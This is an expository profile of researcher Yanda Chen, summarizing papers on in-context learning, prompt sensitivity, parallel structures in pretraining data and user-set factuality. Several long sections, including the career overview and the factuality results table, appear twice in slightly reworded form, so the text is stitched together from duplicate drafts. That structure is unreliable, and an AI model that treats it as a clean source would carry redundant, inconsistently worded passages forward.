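# Yanda Chen: from natural language processing at Columbia to alignment research at Anthropic

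## Education, collaborators and the move to Anthropic

Yanda Chen is a computer scientist who studies how language models learn and how far people can rely on the explanations these models give. Chen earned a bachelor's degree and did doctoral work at Columbia University, then joined the alignment science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Chen's main papers from Columbia examine how a model learns a task from a few examples and whether its explanation of one answer lets a person predict its other answers. Chen's work at Anthropic includes research on removing weapons information from training data.

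A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Most of what it learns comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, changing its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as a question, sometimes preceded by a few worked examples, and it doesn't change the weights. When a model learns a task from those examples, researchers call it in-context learning.

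Nearly everything public under Chen's name is a paper with several authors, and interviews or talks are hard to find. The findings and opinions in each paper therefore belong to everyone who wrote it.

### Research as an undergraduate

According to their 2024 CV, Chen studied for a bachelor's degree from 2017 to 2021, and their first research paper dates from the middle of that period. Earlier work had shown that a neural network could detect aggression and loss in social media posts by gang-involved young people in cities such as Chicago. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that the network's predictions often depended on words like "a" or "on", which carry almost no meaning. Such a system can label someone aggressive because they used one of these words, and its overall accuracy score won't reveal the problem.

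The group asked domain experts to highlight the words in each tweet that justified the label "aggression". They used these highlights, called rationales, to measure how well founded the network's predictions were and to build models with much less of the bias. They concluded that accuracy alone cannot guarantee a good system when the stakes are high. Chen's later work on explanations starts from a similar worry, that a model can produce a good-looking output for reasons its users would not expect.

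Chen released two more papers before or around graduation. Chen's CV lists an internship at IBM Research in 2020. In October of that year, Chen, Md Arafat Sultan and Vittorio Castelli released *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension*, on using artificial examples to train systems that answer questions about a passage. In 2021, Chen and six co-authors published a method for finding sentences in Somali, Swahili or Tagalog that answer an English query. It matched or outperformed several systems that translate the text before searching it.

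The 2021 paper fits the subject of SCRIPTS, a large Columbia project to search, translate and summarize text across languages. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it with $13.9 million between 2017 and 2021. Kathleen McKeown, the professor listed last on both the 2019 and 2021 papers, was leading the project at the time. Douglas Oard of the University of Maryland, a co-author of the 2021 paper, was one of its co-leaders. By the end of the bachelor's degree, Chen had therefore worked in an established research group for at least two years. Columbia University (2021) named Chen one of five winners of that year's Theodore R. Bashkow Award, which goes to computer science seniors who have excelled in independent projects.

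### McKeown, Yu and He

Chen began a PhD at Columbia in September 2021. On her own page, Columbia professor McKeown lists Chen among her graduated PhD students with the note "2024, Anthropic". Yu, also a professor there, lists Chen as a student on a separate page, with the same year and destination.

Only a third-party copy of Chen's profile names a third professor, He He of New York University, as a co-advisor alongside the other two, and her NYU page doesn't mention Chen. But she co-authored at least six of Chen's papers, one more than Yu.

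McKeown has taught at Columbia since 1982 and was the founding director of its Data Science Institute. She works on natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language, particularly on summarization, text generation and the analysis of social media. Zhou Yu designs systems that converse in real time and respond to a user's non-verbal behavior as well as their words. Her team won Amazon's Alexa Prize for social chatbots in 2018. He He's recent research is on understanding large language models, making them more trustworthy and studying how people interact with them. Of the three, her research is the closest to Chen's later work.

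Four papers carry all three names, and Chen Zhao, a researcher at NYU, is on every one of them as well:

- *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning* (2023), on how much a model's answers shift when the prompt changes slightly
- *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a 2023 preprint that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024
- *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), on where the ability to learn from a prompt comes from
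- *Factuality on Demand* (2026), on letting a user set how accurate an answer should be

Outside that core, McKeown and Yu worked with Chen on a paper about transferring in-context learning from one model to another. Of the three, only McKeown worked with Chen on the two undergraduate papers, on a 2024 study that used labels such as "Warm-Agreeable" and "Arrogant-Calculating" to predict how conversations turn out, and on a 2025 follow-up to the explanations paper. Two of her current students also worked on the follow-up.

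The papers that Chen wrote with He but without the Columbia professors seem to have come out of industry internships. In 2021 Chen was at AWS AI, part of Amazon's cloud business, where He herself had spent a year before NYU. *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, which presents a method for fine-tuning a model to learn better from prompts, appeared as a preprint that October. A Microsoft Research page documents the link for the 2023 internship at Microsoft. On it, the researcher Chandan Singh lists Chen among the students Singh helped to mentor that year and describes their project, which was to fine-tune a model so that its explanations of related questions agree with one another.

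An Avanessians Doctoral Fellowship supported Chen during this period, according to the acknowledgements in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). Research programs at IARPA and at DARPA, its counterpart in the US Department of Defense, paid for part of that study, and OpenAI supported the runs on its GPT-4 model.

### Setting the accuracy of an answer

The last of the four papers came out in February 2026, well after Chen had left for Anthropic, but according to a footnote, Chen contributed to it during the Columbia PhD. It combines two methods from the earlier work, creating training data where none exists and checking how useful a model's own signals are.

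When asked for a biography of a minor public figure, a language model will usually mix true statements with false ones. A doctor or lawyer might want only the safe statements, while someone brainstorming would accept a few errors in return for more detail. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set this trade-off by supplying a number c, between 0 and 1, with each question. The model should then give as much information as it can while ensuring that Wikipedia supports at least a fraction c of the answer's separate factual statements.

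No collection of questions with answers at each level of accuracy existed, so the researchers built one. The procedure for a single question runs as follows:

1. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 7 billion weights, writes a biography with no instruction about accuracy.
2. GPT-4 breaks the biography into individual facts.
3. The researchers give each fact back to Mistral and ask whether it is true or false. The probability that Mistral assigns to the word "True", relative to "False", serves as its confidence in the fact.
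4. They delete facts one at a time, starting with the lowest confidence, until the share of correct facts among the rest reaches c.
5. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into a paragraph and keeps the original phrasing where it can.

The procedure removes the facts in which Mistral has the least confidence first, and uses a check against Wikipedia to determine when to stop. If Mistral had high confidence in its mistakes, the procedure would remove correct facts before incorrect ones. The researchers also had a reason to stay close to Mistral's own wording, because earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model only on verified text can make its longer answers less factual.

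They repeated the procedure for ten values of c, from 0.1 to 1.0, on biographies of 500 people. This gave 3,302 training examples and 396 development examples, which they used to fine-tune Mistral. The researchers filter statements only once, when they make the training data, and the fine-tuned model then takes c as part of the prompt. An older approach by Mohri and Hashimoto instead filters doubtful statements out of each response after the model writes it.

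The test used 183 other people. The figures below are the percentage of biographies that reached the level of accuracy in the column heading.

| | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about accuracy | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt only | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Instruction and fine-tuning | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Telling the untrained model how confident to be didn't help, and its scores dropped slightly. This is probably the most practical finding in the paper, since most users would try adding a line to the prompt first. Fine-tuning helped, but the size of the gain varied by level. At the 80% level, Gong and colleagues report a relative gain of 17.2%, which is 2.8 percentage points, or about five more biographies out of 183. The improvement at the strictest level is far more convincing, because neither of the other two methods produced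 a single fully correct biography.

In the bottom row, the fine-tuned model reached 100% more often than 90%, even though a biography with no errors also passes the 90% test. This is possible because each column comes from a separate request with its own value of c. My best guess is that a demand for complete certainty produces a short, safe answer, while a demand for 90% leaves room for statements that turn out wrong.

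## Education, collaborators and the move to Anthropic

Yanda Chen is a computer scientist who studies how language models learn and how far people can rely on the models' explanations. Chen earned a bachelor's degree and did doctoral work at Columbia University in New York, then joined the alignment science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Chen's main papers from Columbia study how a model learns a task from a few examples and whether its explanation of one answer lets a person predict its other answers. Chen's research subjects at Anthropic include removing weapons information from training data.

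A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Most of its learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, changing its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as a question, sometimes preceded by a few worked examples, and it leaves the weights unchanged. When a model learns a task from those examples, researchers call it in-context learning.

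Nearly everything Chen has made public is a co-authored paper, and interviews or talks are hard to find. The findings and opinions in each paper therefore belong to everyone who wrote it.

### Research as an undergraduate

Chen studied for a bachelor's degree from 2017 to 2021, according to their 2024 CV, and co-wrote their first research paper midway through it. Earlier work had shown that a neural network could detect aggression and loss in social media posts by gang-involved young people in cities such as Chicago. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined which words drove the network's predictions and found that they were often words like "a" or "on", which carry almost no meaning. Such a system can label someone aggressive because of a word like "on", and its overall accuracy score won't reveal the problem.

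The group had domain experts highlight the words that explained why a tweet counted as aggression. These highlights, called rationales, let the researchers measure how well founded the network's predictions were and build models with much less of the bias. They concluded that accuracy alone cannot guarantee a good system when the stakes are high. Chen's later work on explanations starts from a similar worry that a model can produce a good-looking output for reasons its users would not expect.

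Chen's CV lists an internship at IBM Research in 2020. In October of that year, according to Chen's page on dblp, an online computer science bibliography, Chen and two co-authors released a paper on using synthetic examples to train reading comprehension systems. In 2021 Chen and six co-authors published a method for finding sentences in Somali, Swahili or Tagalog that are relevant to an English query. The method matched or outperformed several systems that rely on machine translation.

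The cross-language work matches the subject of SCRIPTS, a large Columbia project to process, translate and summarize text across languages. Kathleen McKeown, the professor listed last on both the 2019 and the 2021 paper, was leading the project at the time. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it with $13.9 million between 2017 and 2021. Douglas Oard of the University of Maryland, one of its co-leaders, is also a co-author of the 2021 paper. So Chen had worked with an established research group for about two years by the end of the bachelor's degree. Columbia University (2021) named Chen one of five winners of that year's Theodore R. Bashkow Award, for computer science seniors who have excelled in independent projects.

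### McKeown, Yu and He

Chen began doctoral study at Columbia in September 2021. Two professors there, McKeown and Yu, list Chen as a student on their web pages. McKeown includes Chen among her graduated PhD students with the note "2024, Anthropic", and Yu gives the same year and destination.

Only a third-party copy of Chen's profile lists He He of New York University (NYU) as a co-advisor alongside the other two, and NYU's *He He* page doesn't mention Chen. He He was still a close collaborator, who co-authored at least six of Chen's papers, one more than Yu.

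McKeown has taught at Columbia since 1982 and was the founding director of its Data Science Institute. She works on natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language, and in particular on summarization, text generation and the analysis of social media. Zhou Yu designs systems that interact with people in real time and respond to non-verbal behavior as well as words. Her team won Amazon's Alexa Prize for social chatbots in 2018. He He's recent research is on understanding large language models, making them more trustworthy and studying how people interact with them. Of the three researchers' work, this is the closest to what Chen went on to do.

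The three co-wrote four papers, all with Chen Zhao, a researcher at NYU. Two are about in-context learning, one (2023) on how much a model's answers shift when the prompt changes slightly and the other (2024) on which patterns in pretraining text give rise to the ability. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to let users set how accurate an answer should be.

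Outside that core, McKeown and Yu co-wrote a paper with Chen on transferring in-context learning from one model to another. Of the three, only McKeown is a co-author on the two undergraduate papers and on a 2024 study that used labels such as "Warm-Agreeable" and "Arrogant-Calculating" to predict how conversations turn out. She and two of her current students are also co-authors on a 2025 follow-up to the explanations paper.

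The papers that Chen wrote with He but without the Columbia professors seem to come from internships in industry. Chen was at AWS AI, part of Amazon's cloud business, in 2021, and a paper on fine-tuning models to learn better from prompts appeared that October. He herself had spent a year at AWS before NYU. The link is documented for the 2023 internship at Microsoft, where the researcher Chandan Singh lists Chen on a Microsoft Research page as one of that year's mentees and describes their project as fine-tuning a model so that its explanations of related questions agree with one another.

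An Avanessians Doctoral Fellowship supported Chen during this period, as Chen and colleagues note in their acknowledgements. Research programs at IARPA and its US Defense Department counterpart, DARPA, paid for part of the explanations study, and OpenAI supported the runs on GPT-4.

### Setting the accuracy of an answer

*Factuality on Demand* came out in February 2026, well after Chen had left Columbia, but according to a footnote, Chen worked on it during the PhD. Like the 2020 reading comprehension paper, it relies on synthetic training data.

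Language models asked for a biography of a minor public figure often mix true statements with false ones. A medical or legal user might want only the statements most likely to be true, while someone brainstorming would accept a few errors in return for more detail. Gong and colleagues let the user set this tradeoff with a number c between 0 and 1. Given a question and a value of c, the model should produce an answer o that includes as much information as possible while keeping f(o) ≥ c, where f(o) is the share of the answer's separate factual statements that Wikipedia supports.

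No collection of questions with answers at each level of accuracy existed, so the researchers built one. The procedure for a single question runs as follows:

1. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 7 billion weights, writes a biography with no instruction about accuracy.
2. GPT-4 breaks the biography into individual facts.
3. The researchers give each fact back to Mistral and ask whether it is true or false. The probability that Mistral assigns to the word "True", relative to "False", serves as its confidence in the fact.
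4. They delete facts one at a time, starting with the lowest confidence, until the share of correct facts among the rest reaches c.
5. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into a paragraph and keeps the original phrasing where it can.

The procedure removes facts in order of Mistral's confidence, starting with the lowest, and uses a check against Wikipedia to determine when to stop. If Mistral assigned high confidence to its mistakes, the procedure would remove correct facts before incorrect ones. The researchers also had a reason to stay close to Mistral's own wording, since earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model only on ground-truth information can sometimes make its longer answers less factual.

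They repeated the procedure for ten values of c, from 0.1 to 1.0, on biographies of 500 people. This gave 396 development examples and 3,302 training examples, on which they fine-tuned Mistral. Mohri and Hashimoto's older approach filters a model's output each time someone uses it, whereas these researchers filter only once, when they make the training data. The fine-tuned model then takes c as part of the prompt.

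The test used 183 other people. The figures below are the percentage of biographies that reached the level of accuracy in the column heading.

| | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about accuracy | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt only | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Instruction and fine-tuning | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Telling the original model how confident to be didn't help, and scores dropped slightly. This is probably the paper's most practical finding, since most users would try adding a line to the prompt first. Fine-tuning helped, but the size of the gain varied by level. The paper's headline figure for the 80% level is a relative gain of 17.2%, which is 2.8 percentage points, or about five more biographies out of 183. The improvement at the strictest level is far more convincing, because neither of the other two methods produced any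 fully correct biographies.

In the bottom row, the fine-tuned model met the 100% target more often than the 80% or 90% target, even though a biography with no errors would meet all three. This is possible because each column comes from a separate request with its own value of c. Perhaps asking for complete certainty produces a short, safe answer, while asking for 90% leaves room for statements that turn out to be wrong.

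Even after fine-tuning, the model missed the target in more than three quarters of cases at every level in the table, so a user could not yet treat c as a guarantee. The same automatic scoring method was used both to shape the training data and to grade the results, so any flaw in it would affect both. The claim that improving accuracy did not reduce informativeness is hard to assess because the paper defines informativeness in one place as the number of supported facts relative to length and in another as the total number of facts, "whether correct or not".

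### The dissertation and the move

Chen's dissertation is titled *Towards Data-Efficient and Explainable Large Language Models*. dblp dates it to 2025, although McKeown and Yu both say Chen graduated in 2024. Possibly Chen defended it late in 2024 and formally deposited it in 2025, but this is a guess. The text does not seem to be openly available. In the title, "data-efficient" probably refers to the work on in-context learning and "explainable" to the work on explanations.

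The date of Chen's move to Anthropic is also uncertain, because neither professor's page gives it. By May 2025 Chen was the first of fifteen authors on an Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, so Chen most likely moved in 2024 or early 2025.

The dblp page for Yanda Chen also includes papers on dataset distillation (compressing a training set into a much smaller one), advertising text and wireless communications. These appear to be by other people with the same name, so a publication list drawn from the page needs checking.

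Chen was in contact with future colleagues by 2023. In that year's explanations paper, Chen and co-authors thank Ethan Perez and Peter Hase, among others, for discussions and feedback, and both later co-wrote the May 2025 paper on reasoning models. The acknowledgement doesn't show how Chen came to be hired. The 2023 paper also cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study by Perez, Samuel Bowman and two others. The 2025 paper, which Bowman also co-wrote, has almost the same title.

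## How language models learn from examples in a prompt

Suppose someone wants a language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A prompt for the job could look like this:

> Review: I laughed the whole way through. Label: positive
>
> Review: Two hours of my life I won't get back. Label: negative
>
> Review: The ending more than made up for a slow start. Label:

A capable model will continue with "positive". The rule isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer from two examples that the task is to judge sentiment and that the answer is one of two words. This is called in-context learning, and it lets a user set up a new task in a minute. It is also a little puzzling, because pretraining text rarely contains lists of labelled examples.

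Chen's first paper on how language models learn from examples in a prompt was about improving that ability. Later papers covered when the models' answers are unreliable and where the ability comes from.

### Training on prompts full of examples

The models of 2021 were erratic at this. Putting the same examples in a different order could change the answer, and so could choosing different examples. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning a model on prompts of exactly this form, a project that dates from Chen's internship at AWS. In-context tuning works as follows:

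1. Pick a task from a collection in which every task has a written instruction and labelled examples.
2. Join the instruction, a few of the labelled examples and one more input into a single prompt.
3. Adjust the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the correct label for that last input.
4. Repeat across the collection, then test the model on tasks it has not seen.

Training raises log p(y | I, x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; w), where I is the instruction, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the labelled examples, x is the new input, y is its correct label and w are the model's weights. On an unseen task, the weights stay fixed and the new examples appear only in the prompt.

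The comparison method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), updates the model's weights in a separate round of training for each new task. It looks for starting weights from which a few small updates on the task's examples will produce a good model. In-context tuning instead turns the whole problem into predicting the next word, which a pretrained model already does well.

The researchers tested both on BinaryClfs, a collection of text classification tasks with two possible answers each. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 50%. In-context tuning beat a simplified version of MAML by 6 points and plain prompting by 10, according to the abstract of *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*. In the detailed results, the lead over MAML averaged 5.1 points, with 4.1 for the smaller model and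 5.9 for the larger, so the abstract's 6 points seems to be the larger model's lead, rounded.

In-context tuning also reduced the variance in scores due to the order of the examples by a factor of six, and the variance due to the choice of examples by a factor of two. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical change in score from reordering the examples fell to about 40% of its former size.

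These gains are now mostly of historical interest, since developers routinely fine-tune much larger models on big mixtures of tasks and instructions. It is still in doubt how well models trained to learn from examples generalize. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) distinguish between models explicitly trained for this ability and models that pick it up in ordinary pretraining. They conclude from earlier studies that the first kind generalizes poorly outside its training domain. One such model had learned linear and cosine functions but failed when a task combined the two. That was a model of mathematical functions, though, and a pretrained language model may well do better.

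### Answers that change with the prompt

In-context tuning made the swings smaller without explaining them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, a preprint that reached publication in 2023, measured them directly. They took two models, GPT-J with 6 billion weights and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion, and ten datasets on sentiment, emotion, topics and question answering. They then altered each prompt in one of three ways:

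- replacing the instruction with one that another person had written for the same task
- dropping words from the instruction or paraphrasing it automatically
- reordering the examples

The sensitivity of an answer is the share of altered prompts that change the predicted label. If four of ten altered prompts change a review's predicted label from positive to negative, the sensitivity is 0.4.

Language models often favor one label whatever the prompt contains. A model that answers "positive" to everything looks stable only because it ignores the input. The researchers corrected for this label bias by grouping the model's output probabilities into clusters and matching each cluster to a label, which shifts the boundary between labels. Measured sensitivity then roughly doubled on average and was 2.8 times as high in the most extreme case. Replacing the instruction with one written by another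 person changed the label 43% of the time on GPT-J and 50% on GPT-Neo. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because "Is this product review positive?" and "Would the user recommend this product?" aren't quite the same question.

With the bias removed, sensitive answers were more often wrong. The average correlation between sensitivity and accuracy ranged from −0.28 to −0.40, depending on the model and the type of alteration. The researchers call this strong, which seems overstated, since a correlation of −0.40 accounts for about 16% of the variation. The correlation also varied widely between datasets, from −0.82 on one to slightly above zero on another.

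Their explanation is that a prompt calls up a concept, such as sentiment, and that inputs untypical of that concept will be harder to label and their labels easier to change. They note that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish whether uncertainty causes the sensitivity or why the two go together.

A correlation is still enough to help decide which questions a model should leave unanswered. The group's method, SenSel, runs a question through several altered prompts and withholds the answer if the label changes too often. The usual alternative is to withhold the answer when the model gives its top label a low probability. Chen and colleagues compared the methods by F1 score, a measure of accuracy, averaged over different shares of questions answered. With human-written instructions, SenSel beat the probability method by 4.1 points on GPT-J and 5.0 on GPT-Neo. When the prompts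 differed only in the order of their examples, the lead fell to 3.0 and 1.4 points.

SenSel needs no extra labelled data, but it requires a separate run of the model for each altered prompt. It worked best on tasks where answers were generally sensitive to changes in the prompt, while the probability method did better on tasks where answers were stable, so combining the two might work better than using either alone.

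### Parallel structures in ordinary text

In-context tuning showed that a model can learn the skill from prompts full of examples, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned it from web pages and books, and neither study addressed how. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues looked for something in ordinary text that could teach a model the same skill.

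Their candidate is the parallel structure, a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. In a news passage about infant deaths, "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013" form such a pair, as do "among Palestine" and "in Gaza", which both place something in the same region. Each pair resembles two examples of one small task, such as naming a year or a place. Formally, a phrase consists of a context c and a final token x (a token is a word or part of a word), and two phrases are parallel if they come from the same probability distribution.

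With only two phrases to compare, ordinary statistical tests are no use. The researchers relied on a different idea, that practice on one example of a task should help with another example of the same task. Their strength score has two steps. First, they train a model on the earlier phrase for a single step of size η:

w′ = w + η∇ log p(x₁ | c₁; w)

Then they measure how much this helps with the later phrase:

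strength = log p(x₂ | c₂; w′) − log p(x₂ | c₂; w)

If training the model for one step on "again in 2015" makes "2013" more likely after "Infant mortality in", the pair gets a positive score. Scoring every pair separately would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained on batches of 128 earlier phrases and limited the later phrases to 12 tokens. The approximate scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the exact ones on a sample of 10,000 text windows. Training in batches identifies a region of text that helps the model predict the later phrase, but not the exact phrase it pairs with.

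Many of the top-scoring pairs were simple repetitions or matching punctuation. Others, such as basketball players followed by their positions, depended on knowledge. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, which might help explain how models can use examples from early in a long prompt.

To find out whether these pairs matter, the researchers used data ablation, which removes or corrupts part of the training data to see which ability suffers. (Pretraining data filtering, a subject of Chen's later work at Anthropic, removes data to keep a model from learning something.) They replaced the last token of each top-scoring later phrase with a random token, so that "Infant mortality in" might be followed by "guitar". They corrupted the data at four levels, from 5% to 20%, and continued pretraining four sizes of GPT-2 on it. Since any noise can damage a model, they also trained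 copies on text with the same number of random replacements in randomly chosen places.

The test had nine simple tasks, including changing a verb's tense, telling synonyms from antonyms and copying the input. Each prompt contained 64, 96 or 128 examples. The scores below are average percentage points above guessing, and the last column is calculated from the results table in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*.

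| GPT-2 size | Clean text | Random corruption | Parallel structures corrupted | Loss against clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (117 million weights) | 22.4 | 17.3 | 5.1 | 77% |
| Medium (345 million) | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 52% |
| Large (744 million) | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 37% |
| XL (about 1.5 billion) | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 | 38% |

Corrupting parallel structures reduced in-context accuracy by an average of 51.1% across the four model sizes, compared with 1.5% for random corruption. Both effects varied with model size. Random corruption reduced accuracy by 23% in the smallest model, made no difference in the next, and increased accuracy by 10% and 6% in the two largest. The smallest model also accounts for much of the 51.1% average, and the relative loss in the two largest models was about half as large as in the smallest.

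Whether the effect fades with size depends on how it is measured. The gap in points against random corruption, arguably the fairer comparison, is 12 for the smallest model and 17 or 18 for each of the others. So parallel structures still mattered in the largest model, but these figures are a poor guide to how much such structures would matter in a model a hundred times larger.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

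Repetition is the most obvious rival explanation, since it is a special case of parallel structure and other researchers had already linked it to in-context learning. Chen and colleagues therefore reran the ablation but left intact any pair whose phrases end in the same two tokens. Performance still fell by 37.9% on average, far more than from random corruption. Even the copying score fell by about 82%, although the repetitions were intact. They take this as a sign that models apply what they learn from one kind of pattern to another.

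The results by model size support the researchers' argument less strongly than the averages do. When they corrupted parallel structures but left repetitions intact, the loss was 67% in the smallest model and only 18% in the largest, whose performance on verb inflection didn't drop at all. When they corrupted parallel structures of every kind, the largest model lost 55% on the five symbolic tasks, such as copying and pattern completion, and 27% on the four language tasks. Repetition may therefore account for more of the result in larger models than the overall averages suggest.

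They also considered long-range dependency, where a word becomes easier to predict when the model can see much earlier text. Corrupting such words outside parallel structures reduced performance by 17.5% on average, and by less than 3% in the two largest models.

A third possibility was that the corrupted text had made the models worse at the tasks themselves, rather than at learning them from a prompt. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning each model on 128 examples per task. Models trained on the two kinds of corrupted text then scored within half a point of each other at every model size, so the damage was specific to learning tasks from a prompt.

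The study's main weakness is that every model had already learned from clean text before it saw any corrupted text, because training from scratch was too expensive. The researchers corrupted the relevant tokens instead of skipping them because they wanted the models to unlearn what they knew. But a model that is repeatedly trained on random words exactly where the context points to a particular one may learn to rely less on context in general. The experiment is good evidence that in-context learning depends on these patterns in some way, but weaker evidence that the ability first came from them, which is what the word "yield" in the title implies.

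The study also used GPT-2 Small to do the scoring for all four model sizes, so it may not have corrupted patterns that only a larger model can use. The tasks had to be easy because models this small fail at most complex tasks.

### Experiments since 2024

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of experiment that Chen's group lacked the resources to run, but only for repetition. They targeted induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads appear suddenly in ordinary training, and Olsson and colleagues suggested in 2022 that their appearance starts in-context learning in general.

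Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights from scratch without changing the training text. They excluded from the training signal every position where copying from an earlier matching pair of tokens would have given the right answer, about 32% of the total. The resulting model copied random sequences 66% less than a normally trained one. The two models scored almost the same, 19.5% against 20.6%, on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs. When the researchers made sure that the correct answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, which suggests that part of the normal model's earlier score had come from copying labels.

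This supports the view of Chen and colleagues that repetition alone doesn't explain how models learn from examples. The experiment doesn't test parallel structures in general, although one variant comes close. In that variant, Şahin and colleagues also left out positions where the earlier pair of tokens was similar but not identical, which removed more than half of the training signal. Among tasks that showed a clear difference, the resulting model did worse than a normal one on most, but better on most when the examples didn't contain the answer. Models can therefore still learn from examples after losing much of this signal, at least when training skips the patterns instead of scrambling them. All the accuracies are low, and the main results come from a single run of each model.

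Breslow and colleagues raised a different challenge by testing Evo2, a model trained to predict the next letter in genetic sequences. They invented 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, wrote the examples in DNA letters for Evo2 and in digits for the language model Qwen3, and counted how often each model applied the rule correctly to a new string. Both improved by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the larger Evo2 models passed 40% and the largest Qwen3 model came close to 35%. The researchers warn that the format may favor Evo2, so the comparison matters less than the finding that a model not trained on human language can learn from examples in a prompt.

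They present the result as a challenge to explanations based on special features of language, among which they list parallel structures. They accept that both views could be right if language and DNA share the relevant features. That seems likely to me, because the strength score doesn't use grammar or meaning. Genetic sequences are full of recurring motifs, and a researcher could compute the same score for them.

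Work with artificial data also suggests that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't depend on anything unique to language. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a model pretrained on sequences from a self-play process that keeps producing new material. The model improved on all six in-context tasks in the paper. A model trained on a fixed artificial grammar became good at recalling earlier pairs but improved little on the other five tasks. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the diversity of patterns matters.

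However, more variety may also have a drawback. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) mathematically analyze data in which rare cases are relatively common. Such data help a model select the right task when the prompt differs from its training, but they make it generalize worse, especially when data are scarce.

Chen and colleagues had hoped that their findings would help others build better pretraining data, and researchers are now trying this directly. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes an experiment that continued pretraining a model with 1.7 billion weights and replaced about 3% of the training text, in some runs with passages that define a term and use it later. This is close to the reverse of Chen's ablation, since it adds useful patterns instead of damaging them. At that size, none of the outside tests of more complex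 skills met the qualification threshold the researchers set in advance. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), based on 64 training runs from scratch with up to 8 billion weights, recommends including examples of in-context reasoning early in pretraining rather than saving them for later stages.

### Confidence in single facts

Chen's most recent paper from the Columbia years, *Factuality on Demand*, returns to SenSel's problem of telling when a model is likely to be wrong. Chen shares first authorship with Ziwei Gong. The newer method teaches a model to leave out only the doubtful parts of an answer, whereas SenSel withholds the whole answer. Gong and colleagues rank facts by probability. The SenSel study found that stability across prompts predicted errors better than probability did, at least for classification, so an obvious next step would be to rank facts by stability.

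The ranking also affected which training examples the researchers could make. Ten accuracy levels for each of the 450 people in the training set could have given 4,500 examples, but the researchers made 3,302. They created no example if deleting statements, starting with the least confident, never reached the target accuracy. At the 100% level, this happens whenever the model's most confident statement is false. The 100% examples therefore come only from people about whom that statement was right, which may be one reason the model often missed the target on new people.

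On average, the fine-tuned model's answers became more accurate as users asked for more accuracy, while the original model showed no consistent trend. At equal accuracy, the fine-tuned model also gave more information than the original model with the same instruction, but Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is not large. They tested only English biographies and a single model.

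## Whether a model's explanations predict its behaviour

The network in Chen's first paper flagged aggression in social media posts and was the most accurate of its kind. Zhong and colleagues hid one word of a post at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in the label "aggression" dropped. They found that the network relied on the words "a" and "on". Of the 419 posts it labelled as aggression, "on" was the most influential word in 24 and "a" in 15.

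They then added each of the two words to other posts, using a language model to find the position where it sounded most natural, and kept the 800 most natural results for each word. Adding "on" switched the network's label from non-aggression to aggression in about 5% of these posts, and adding "a" did so in about 3%. In a live system that scans millions of posts, this could change the labels of tens of thousands.

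The group trained its own network to focus on the words that experts had highlighted. It scored 69.8 on a standard measure of accuracy, barely above the old network's 69.4, but its behaviour changed more than that difference suggests. Its most influential word was one of the experts' choices in 69% of posts, up from 54%. Adding "a" changed about half as many labels as in the old network, and adding "on" changed about a third fewer, although the new network did slightly worse with "that" and "da".

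### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

Hiding words one by one gives only a list of influential words. A user can instead ask a large language model to explain its answer and get a fluent paragraph, but it is much less clear how useful that explanation is.

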